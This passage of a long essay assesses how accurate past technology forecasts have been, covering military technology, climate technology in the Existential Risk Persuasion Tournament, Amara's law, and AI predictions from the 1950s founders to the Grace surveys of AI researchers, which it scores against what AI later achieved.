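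A visible trend also isn't enough to make forecasts accurate. Kurzweil built his predictions on exponential progress in computing, but Dan Luu, the strict grader, accepted only 7% of them and lists extrapolation from past trends among the methods Kurzweil relied on. The trend in computing power could continue while people still preferred typing to dictation. Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts mostly named broad uses, such as computers in business, and left open how people would use them.

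### Military forecasts for 2020

A later study, Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), found a similar gap between fields. Kott and Perconti collected forecasts of ground-warfare technology in 2020 published between 1991 and 2000. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They turned the forecasts into 81 short statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing answer, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

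The average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, cyberattacks and command systems, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If only scores above 0.5 count, the figures are 32 and 27, and chance would produce a gap that large about 3.5% of the time. Both calculations treat the forecasts as independent, but at least 14 of the forecasts mention drones, so the true uncertainty is larger.

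The scientists counted a technology as available if any advanced country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use by 2020. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored whether armies had adopted it widely, because that depends on wars and politics. The scores are therefore about capability. They also make nearly every wrong forecast one that was too early, so physical technologies were too early more often than information technologies were. (Kott and Perconti published the scores in 2018, so a few of the failures may still have come true in time.)

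At least five statements predicted that something would not exist by 2020, so they could be wrong only by putting the technology too late. One was that networks would lack the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield. Troops now routinely watch live drone video, so that forecaster underestimated information technology. But five statements are too few to show a general tendency, and Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, an omission they call perhaps their most serious limitation.

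They also removed caveats, scoring a forecast that a weapon might be possible with enough progress in research as a claim that it would exist. This makes the original forecasters look more confident, and more often too early, than they were. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, tell NATO readers that accuracy was "76% or better", depending on the definition. They got their highest figure, 89%, by counting a forecast as correct if it pointed to a promising line of research, even if the system didn't exist yet, so that figure doesn't measure how well forecasters predicted when a technology would arrive.

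The division between information and physical technologies doesn't fit every list of forecasts. In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) looked back at the 1964 RAND survey, which he had run with Helmer. He counted data banks and automatic translation as on target, but also organ transplants, oral contraceptives, ultra-light materials and desalination. The big misses included fusion power, weather control and a crewed landing on Mars. Gordon calls his review cursory, and he graded generously. He counted control of hereditary defects as on target because it had become feasible, whereas Mullins's team looked for an approved treatment and found none. Still, the list suggests that forecasts of physical technologies fail most often when the technology needs a vast project or a scientific breakthrough. Experts' forecasts for solar panels, which are also physical, were too late.

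### The same forecasters on AI and climate technology

Differences between fields could reflect differences between the people who forecast them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mostly avoids this problem because it asked one pool of forecasters about several fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022. They first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers then placed superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged the groups so that participants could argue and revise their answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,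 the incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's accuracy. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table gives some results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH is a test of competition mathematics, MMLU covers exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. For these tests, the percentages are the probabilities forecasters gave to the scores AI reached.

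| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Reached |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Reached |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Reached |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
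| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups predicted AI progress too late and progress in the two climate technologies too early. The AI errors are slightly less extreme than the percentages suggest. If each percentage is the probability a group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50%, not 100%, because AI should do better than expected half the time. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the four outcomes were independent, an unbiased forecaster would average 24.6% or lower about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or lower about 0.1% of the time. But better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so one unexpected advance could have caused all four errors.

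The climate errors are large when converted into years. If the cost of green hydrogen falls by 10% a year from 2024, it will reach the superforecasters' figure in about five years and the experts' in about seven. If direct air capture doubles every year, it will reach the superforecasters' figure in five years and the experts' in about six. Even if both technologies improve that fast, forecasts made only about two years ahead would be at least five years too early.

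Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on all six questions. They were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and air capture, so forecasts of slower progress were not consistently more accurate.

The comparison still mixes two things. The AI questions were about capability, while the amount of CO₂ captured is a measure of deployment. If people are generally too late about capability and too early about deployment, the technologies themselves might make no difference. Hydrogen is evidence against that explanation. Its cost was higher than forecasters expected, whereas the costs of solar panels, wind power and batteries were lower than experts had expected. All four forecasts were about the cost of energy equipment or its output, so the kind of technology seems to matter even when the kind of question stays the same. (Different people made the earlier forecasts,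 in different years, and those who answered in 2022 may have learned too well from solar power's success.)

Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it beat only the no-change rule, and the evidence for that is weak. The institute explains that many questions concerned either unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule will always be too late in predicting improvement, so its good overall score is no reason to use it for AI.

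The organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views of long-run risk to trust. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The scored questions haven't settled the disagreement, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

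One possible reason is that the errors went in opposite directions in different fields. Someone who expects rapid progress everywhere would do well on AI and badly on hydrogen, and might get an average score overall. Accuracy on AI questions alone would better indicate who is right about AI, but four related outcomes are too few to measure it. The next questions resolve in 2030 and will again cover hydrogen and air capture.

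### Amara's law

The saying about the short and long run is usually called Amara's law, after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978, but Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says that the date is unclear and that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a similar "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), a handbook on Delphi surveys, also includes "Optimism-Pessimism Bias" in a checklist of eight pitfalls.

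The law is hard to test because it doesn't define where the short run ends, so almost any error can count as support for it. Ridley has suggested that the short run ends after about 15 years. In a passage from *How Innovation Works* that Noah Zender quotes, he says that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first twenty. Ten-year forecasts should therefore be too early by Ridley's version of the law and too late by Licklider's.

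Straight-line thinking could produce the pattern Ridley describes. Suppose a technology's effect after t years is t² units, but forecasters expect 15t. After 10 years they expect 150 units and see 100, after 15 years they are exactly right, and after 20 years they expect 300 units and see 400. Their forecast date for reaching 150 units is 2.2 years too early, and their date for reaching 300 is 2.7 years too late.

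Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives an economic explanation. In the short run, technologists overlook mundane obstacles such as purchasing rules, staff training and what customers want. VideaHealth, for example, sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but the company succeeded after it learned that they wanted coloured overlays they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. In the long run, technologists overlook the combined effect of many separate changes. MP3 compression worked well in the 1990s, but the music industry spent years fighting over it before licences, phones and subscriptions made streaming normal.

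Both halves of this explanation concern deployment, so the law could be true of economic effects and still be no guide to capability. The examples also benefit from hindsight. Digital music recovered after disappointing people. A technology that disappeared instead would be a counterexample to the second half of the law, but an essay about technologies that changed the world would leave it out.

Few data sets test the law directly. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast, a long-running forecasting project that predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. At ten-year horizons, its average error was "+3/-1 years". Kott and Perconti don't explain the signs, but if plus means that adoption came later than forecast, the forecasts erred more towards too early than too late, which fits Ridley's version. They also cite a study of 18 forecasts about mental health care,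 made in 1981 for 2011. Half predicted that something would happen and half that it wouldn't, so the errors could show a direction, since a wrong forecast in the first half was too early and one in the second half was too late. But Kott and Perconti report only that 13 of the 18 were correct, not which half the five errors came from. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

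Larger samples give the law little support. Mullins found no tendency in either direction as horizons lengthened beyond ten years, although the second half of the law implies that distant forecasts should be too late. The RAND experts forecast a Moon base and a crewed Mars flight 20 years ahead, and both are now more than 40 years overdue.

Longer horizons seem to make forecasts less accurate. Kott and Perconti report that in the study by Fye and colleagues, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Kott and Perconti's own average for forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead was 0.76, but they scored forecasts by a different rule. Fye and colleagues used the same 30% rule as Mullins, which also fails forecasts whose predicted date was much too late. If a 1995 forecast predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail by that rule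 but succeed by Kott and Perconti's.

Scoring can also make forecasts appear to follow Amara's law when they don't. Suppose a researcher in 2015 scores forecasts made in 1990. A forecast for 1995 can be at most five years too late, but by 2015 it can have proved up to 20 years too early. A forecast for 2010 can be up to 20 years too late, but by 2015 it can have proved at most five years too early. If all errors of up to ten years are equally likely within those limits, the 1995 forecasts will look 2.5 years too early on average and the 2010 forecasts 2.5 years too late, even if the forecasters treated short-range and long-range forecasts alike.

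Comparing different technologies at the same horizon is more informative, and it shows that horizon alone doesn't decide the direction. At two or three years, the tournament's forecasters were too late about AI and too early about hydrogen. At 20 years or more, experts were too late about cheap solar panels and too early about Moon bases. In Japan's surveys, many life science developments predicted for distant dates came early, but hardly any energy or space developments did.

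### Direction by technology

The technologies that experts predicted too late, such as solar panels and AI models, tend to be ones that developers can improve in quick cycles. Those they predicted too early more often need large plants, public money or new infrastructure. This resembles Albright's advice to look for sustained trends, but such a pattern is easy to find once the outcomes are known. Even a sustained trend can mislead forecasters, as it did when onshore wind costs began to fall much faster than before.

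The table treats cost as part of capability. The last column rates only the evidence about direction.

| Technology | Capability or cost | Deployment | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, up to three years ahead | Too late | No result in the tournament findings above | Moderate: large errors, but related outcomes |
| Computing and communication, 1967 list | About right by 2000, possibly too late | Included in the same score | Weak: no dates of arrival |
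| Military information technology | Mostly right by 2020 | Not scored | Weak: the scoring hides forecasts that were too late |
| Military weapons, armour and vehicles | Too early more often than information technology | Not scored | Moderate: 43 forecasts, many of them related |
| Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries | Too late | Too late for solar power | Strong for the period studied, but they shared many policies |
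| Green hydrogen | Too early | Not scored | Weak: one question |
| Direct air capture | Not scored | Too early | Weak to moderate: one question, very large error |
| Driverless taxis | Too early by executives, too late by Brooks, if Waymo's service counts | Too early | Moderate for deployment, but mostly from executives |
| Moon bases and crewed Mars flights | Too early | Too early | Moderate: errors of decades, but one main cause |
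| Life science in Japan's surveys | Often too late | Not scored separately | Weak: assessors scored many forecasts before their dates |

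## AI forecasts made before 2016

In the 1950s and 1960s, some of AI's founders wrongly expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. People who discount AI forecasts usually have these predictions in mind. In the 2022 tournament, however, experts and superforecasters both predicted AI progress too late.

### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with Allen Newell, another founder of AI. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020). A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Computers would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.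 Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" (full wording quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein).

The chess prediction was 30 years too early, because IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. The theorem prediction was at least 29 years too early. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but people had posed the problem, so the program proved the theorem without discovering it. The other two predictions are hard to score. Simon told his audience that a competent judge already found one computer's music "aesthetically interesting", so a generous scorer could say that the music prediction had nearly come true before he made it. The psychology prediction is so broad that any theory comparing the mind to a program could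 satisfy it.

Simon later judged his four predictions generously. In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The mathematician Richard Bellman had been less impressed, and in his 1958 *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* he jokingly advised would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. The advice has some merit, because a forecaster who says that something will happen can always say later that it hasn't happened yet.

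Simon also famously said that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite a 1965 book for this, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser isn't sure that he meant anything like high-level machine intelligence. But comparative advantage depends on who can do a job most economically, so people could keep it even if machines could do every job. The context therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about capability, which is now more than 46 years too early.

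The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. A colleague who had spent a lot of time with Darrach also complained of imaginary quotations. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor as fit to explore the Moon.

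Minsky later recalled agreeing with his fellow founder John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. McCarthy was giving a similar range by 1972, but Muehlhauser couldn't confirm that Minsky held this view in 1970. Minsky did write in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, he expected this by 1997, so he was too early even without the disputed remark.

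The mathematician I. J. Good postponed his date for advanced machine intelligence by 16 years in less than a decade. In 1962 he guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity in 1994, give or take ten years.

AI's founders also had reasons for optimism unrelated to attracting money. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many of them thought the ability to play great chess was the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to mastering everything. Deep Blue mastered chess 30 years later than Simon and Newell expected, and it could do little else.

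### How many researchers agreed with them

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that some, but not all, early AI researchers shared it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, but in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for faster progress at a panel in 1961 and told them he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

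It's hard to know how many researchers agreed with Shannon, because most early AI papers contain no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected a long wait may have had less reason to raise the subject. He guesses that in the 1960s he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the question, but would probably have agreed with Shannon after more than 40. He admits that he can't know how he would have judged the arguments without hindsight.

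The optimism faded in the early to mid-1970s, when methods that had worked on simplified problems failed on harder ones. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

A second boom began in the early 1980s. Muehlhauser thinks it was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Some of these worked, including one that saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser examined includes only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, when senior members of the field warned that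 expectations were too high. The disappointment that followed is therefore evidence that people promised too much from AI products, but not that they predicted human-level AI too early.

### Michie's survey

The first known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results the next year. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years.

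Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the respondents to Michie's poll don't seem especially optimistic. Their median answer was 50 years, compared with 30 to 40 in most later surveys. Sixty-three of them answered this question, while the main collection of AI predictions contained only 11 others from before 1980, so most of the evidence about what researchers expected in those years comes from this rarely quoted poll.

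The median answer pointed to 2022, and its accuracy depends on the standard used. If today's AI models already show adult human intelligence, the median was at most a few years too early. If the standard is machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, such machines don't exist yet, so the median is more than four years too early and the error is growing. The 27% who said 20 years or less were at least 30 years too early by either standard. The 42% who said "more than 50 years" can't be scored as too late, because their answer has no upper limit.

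The options were also widely spaced. Grace thinks there were only five, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen 50. If the 32%'s actual expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014, and the error is eight years larger. Michie said little in his article about how the poll worked, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it isn't clear that he ran it himself.

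A poll from 1972 also can't show what researchers thought in 1960, when the hype was newer. But it came only two years after the *Life* article, in which Darrach wrote that AI researchers who thought Minsky's timetable wishful commonly asked for 15 years instead. Even if Darrach reported them accurately, those researchers were more optimistic than most people in the poll, nearly three-quarters of whom expected to wait more than 20 years.

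### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in AI forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if the forecaster named one, and the median expert's answer if the source was a group. A survey of dozens of people therefore counted the same as one person's remark.

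Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The horizons of the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. A common explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too distant for the forecast to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala rejected a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

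The cluster is weaker evidence of over-promising than it looks, because two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it. The comparison with failed predictions doesn't add much either. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if it named a date before then, so only the oldest failed predictions could have had long horizons. None of the 95 predictions could yet have proved too late, because human-level AI hadn't arrived.

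Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column, and both Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column was one of eight that recorded how the forecaster had arrived at the date, and it marked predictions that rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. It was misread as showing which forecasters were experts, so Kurzweil, Brooks and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts.

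Armstrong then compared the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the full breadth of human abilities.

| Group | Human-level AI 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
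| All | 36% | 22% |

Forecasts differed by group, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers and futurists were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict AI in about 20 years. Among the other AI researchers, nearly as many expected to wait more than 75 years as expected to wait about 20. Some of those distant dates may prove much too late. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a 2012 forecast that it was 75 years away will have been 57 years too late.

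The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its individual forecasts and found that 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, 23 from one set of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five from the earliest AI scientists.

### Who publishes and who enters the field

Forecasters who expect AI soon are more likely to end up in a collection of forecasts, even without any incentive to promise early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years is more likely to worry about it, and so to write about it, than someone who expects it in a hundred. And if ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others probably won't, so a collector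 will find mostly the earlier dates.

People who collect predictions can add to the selection bias. An earlier version of the Singularity Institute's data counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction of AI by 2029, but left out Kapor's side. Surveys have less of this bias because people who agree to take part give their views, whatever those are.

AI Impacts roughly estimates that the median predicted date in public statements is less than a decade earlier than in surveys. That gap is small compared with the founders' errors, but it is probably larger for the few statements that people still quote, because people quote them for their striking dates.

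Surveys of AI researchers are still subject to one kind of selection bias, because people who expect AI to succeed soon are more likely to work in the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who in turn expected it earlier than people outside the field. It concludes that experts' forecasts are probably too early, perhaps by decades.

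The gap may be real without reflecting bias. Like Tichy's comparison of Austrian experts, it shows that the groups disagree but not which is right, and AI Impacts accepts that the AGI researchers may have known more. An AGI researcher who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 20 years away was predicting it for 2030, which no longer looks especially early.

### Computer Go

The best-known AI forecasts that were too late were about Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Soon after Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Hut's forecast was therefore about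 81 years too late, and Coulom's about eight.

In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, predicted that a machine would play Go at world-champion strength within ten years. He was right about the timing, but he expected the machine to win by searching huge numbers of moves, as Deep Blue had, whereas AlphaGo depended on neural networks trained to evaluate positions.

These remarks don't show what Go programmers in general expected. People repeat Hut's and Coulom's predictions because AlphaGo proved them wrong, just as they repeat Simon's because chess took much longer than he predicted.

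Some survey dates were also too late. Clark (2017), in *AI isn't prediction, it's happening*, summarises a 2011 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the level of a third-grade pupil by 2030, and put Nobel-level research at 2045. AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so the 2030 date was five or more years too late, at least for schoolwork.

### The founders and the field

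Before 2016, AI's best-remembered forecasters showed a strong tendency to predict advances too early, but the field as a whole showed only a weak one. The founders missed by decades, nearly always by predicting too early. In the 1972 poll, about 59% of researchers chose periods that have now ended, so most of them were also too early if human-level AI is defined strictly. But the median forecast has so far missed by only four to 12 years, on a horizon of more than 40 years.

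Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on human-level AI between that poll and 2005, and most of the dates predicted in later surveys are still to come. Experts in a 2014 survey that Clark describes gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, so it's too soon to say whether they were early or late. The founders' mistakes are a good reason to distrust a bold date from one prominent researcher, but they give little reason to move the median date of a survey.

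## AI forecasts made since 2016 that can now be scored

Most of the dates researchers have given in surveys for human-level AI are still to come. But the researchers also predicted when AI would manage dozens of narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay or proving a theorem. AI has since done many of these, a few of them decades earlier than researchers expected.

### The surveys of AI researchers

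Katja Grace has led the best-known series of surveys, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of the first. In October 2025 Grace wrote in *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, had listed none on its blog by May 2026.

| Survey | Researchers invited | Replies | Response rate | Tasks |
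|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 32 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | About 17% | 32 |
| 2023 | Authors in six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

Survey respondents forecast when each task will become feasible. In 2023, Grace and colleagues told them that a task is feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, even if it chose not to. Half of the respondents named the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, which tends to produce later forecasts. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally.

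Each person answered questions about only a few tasks, to keep the survey short. In 2023 that still left about 250 estimates per task, but in 2016 some tasks had as few as 24.

The invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views would be no more likely than others to reply. In 2023 the organisers also paid respondents $50. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, which was the main imbalance the organisers found. The survey may therefore have missed some of the people who knew most about unreleased systems. Few respondents had much practice forecasting AI, since only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when machines would outperform people at everything.

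### Twelve forecasts and what happened

The table compares some of the surveys' median forecast dates with the first public demonstration of each task. Forecast dates are counted from June 2016 or October 2023, when the researchers answered. If nobody had demonstrated a task by the end of 2025, the error is measured only to then, so it is a minimum.

| Task | Survey | Median date | What happened | Error (years) |
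|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | −1 |
| Outscore professional testers on all Atari games | 2016 | 2025 | Agent57 did so on the standard 57 games in 2020 | −5 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2016 | 2023 | EfficientZero needed two hours in 2021 | More than +2 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2016 | 2024 | Codex, 2021 | −3 |
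| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2016 | 2024 | Whisper, 2022 | −2 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2016 | 2026 | ChatGPT, 2022 | −4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | −25 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2016 | 2059 | An unreleased OpenAI model, 2026 | −33 |
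| The same task | 2023 | 2045 | The same model | −19 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | −24 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Robots could fold laundry, but more slowly | More than +3 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2016 | 2024 | Not shown | More than +1 |

AI progress has come a few years earlier than researchers predicted in text and code, decades earlier in mathematics, and more slowly than predicted in robotics. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. In 2016, researchers did not expect a result like this until the middle of the century.

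Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the average predicted wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by about six years among respondents who gave their forecasts in years. Their average predicted wait for AI to produce publishable theorems hardly changed, but answers varied so much that the surveys could have missed a change of several years.

There is less evidence on robots. Only two of the 2016 survey's physical tasks had median dates before 2026, and about 30 people answered each. The third physical task, in which a two-legged robot outruns the fastest people over five kilometres, had a median of 2028, so that forecast can't yet have proved too early. But an earlier assessment, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, found a similar split when it judged whether each task was feasible by February 2023. Text generation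 and coding had moved faster than researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. The researchers' probabilities still scored better than they would have with the dates shuffled among the tasks, so the researchers had some idea of which areas would move first.

The table can't show how large the overall lean is, because it is too soon for a forecast for 2050 to have proved too early, but it can already have proved too late. A fairer test uses the 20 tasks that the 2016 respondents expected within ten years. All of those median dates had passed by the middle of 2026, so if the forecasts had no lean, somewhat more than half of the tasks should have been done by then. On a rough count, AI had clearly done 12 by the end of 2025 and had not done four, and the other four are disputed, which is about what unbiased forecasts would produce. The forecasts that proved too late were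 mostly for tasks that researchers thought were far off, especially in mathematics.

### Where the wording decides the date

Some of the errors in the table depend on a generous reading of the question. The theorem task required AI to come up with theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). But people had chosen the problems. They gave the model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A strict scorer could therefore say that AI hasn't yet done the task. The famous-problem task ruled out human input once AI had a list of problems, so a strict score would depend on how much the people behind the Riemann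 proof contributed.

These objections affect the size of the errors more than their direction. Even if AI doesn't meet the strictest reading of both tasks until 2036, the 2016 forecast for theorems will be 23 years too late and the 2023 forecast for a famous problem 14 years too late.

Whether the forecast for StarCraft II, a fast-moving strategy game, was too early or too late also depends on how its wording is interpreted. The median forecast was that by 2022 AI would beat the best players at least half the time, using only a video of the screen. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but it took in data through a special interface, and some of the best players could still beat it. The forecast was three years too late if AlphaStar counts, and more than three years too early if it doesn't.

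Forecasts of when a task will be "feasible" are hard to score because a laboratory may be able to do something without ever attempting it. In 2016 researchers expected AI to outplay the best people at Angry Birds by 2019, but people kept beating the programs at the game's annual AI contest after that. Few large laboratories were trying. Perhaps one of them could have won within a year if it had tried, which would make the forecast right but impossible to prove. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked instead when AI would achieve each milestone publicly. That date is easier to check, though it also depends on what companies choose to attempt and reveal.

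The phone banking forecast is also hard to score, because it required AI to serve customers as well as human operators "without annoying customers more than humans", and there is no agreed measure of annoyance.

Sources sometimes disagree about what date was forecast. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates that seem to come from the 2016 survey, but some differ from those Grace and colleagues published. One task was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played, about 50,000. Asterisk gives mid-2024 and the original paper gives 2034. The programs that followed AlphaGo learned from millions of games, so the forecast was too early if the date was mid-2024 and can't be scored yet if it was 2034. The paper averaged everyone's probability curves, so a few very distant answers can make its date later, whereas Asterisk's rounder figures look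 like ordinary medians of people's answers.

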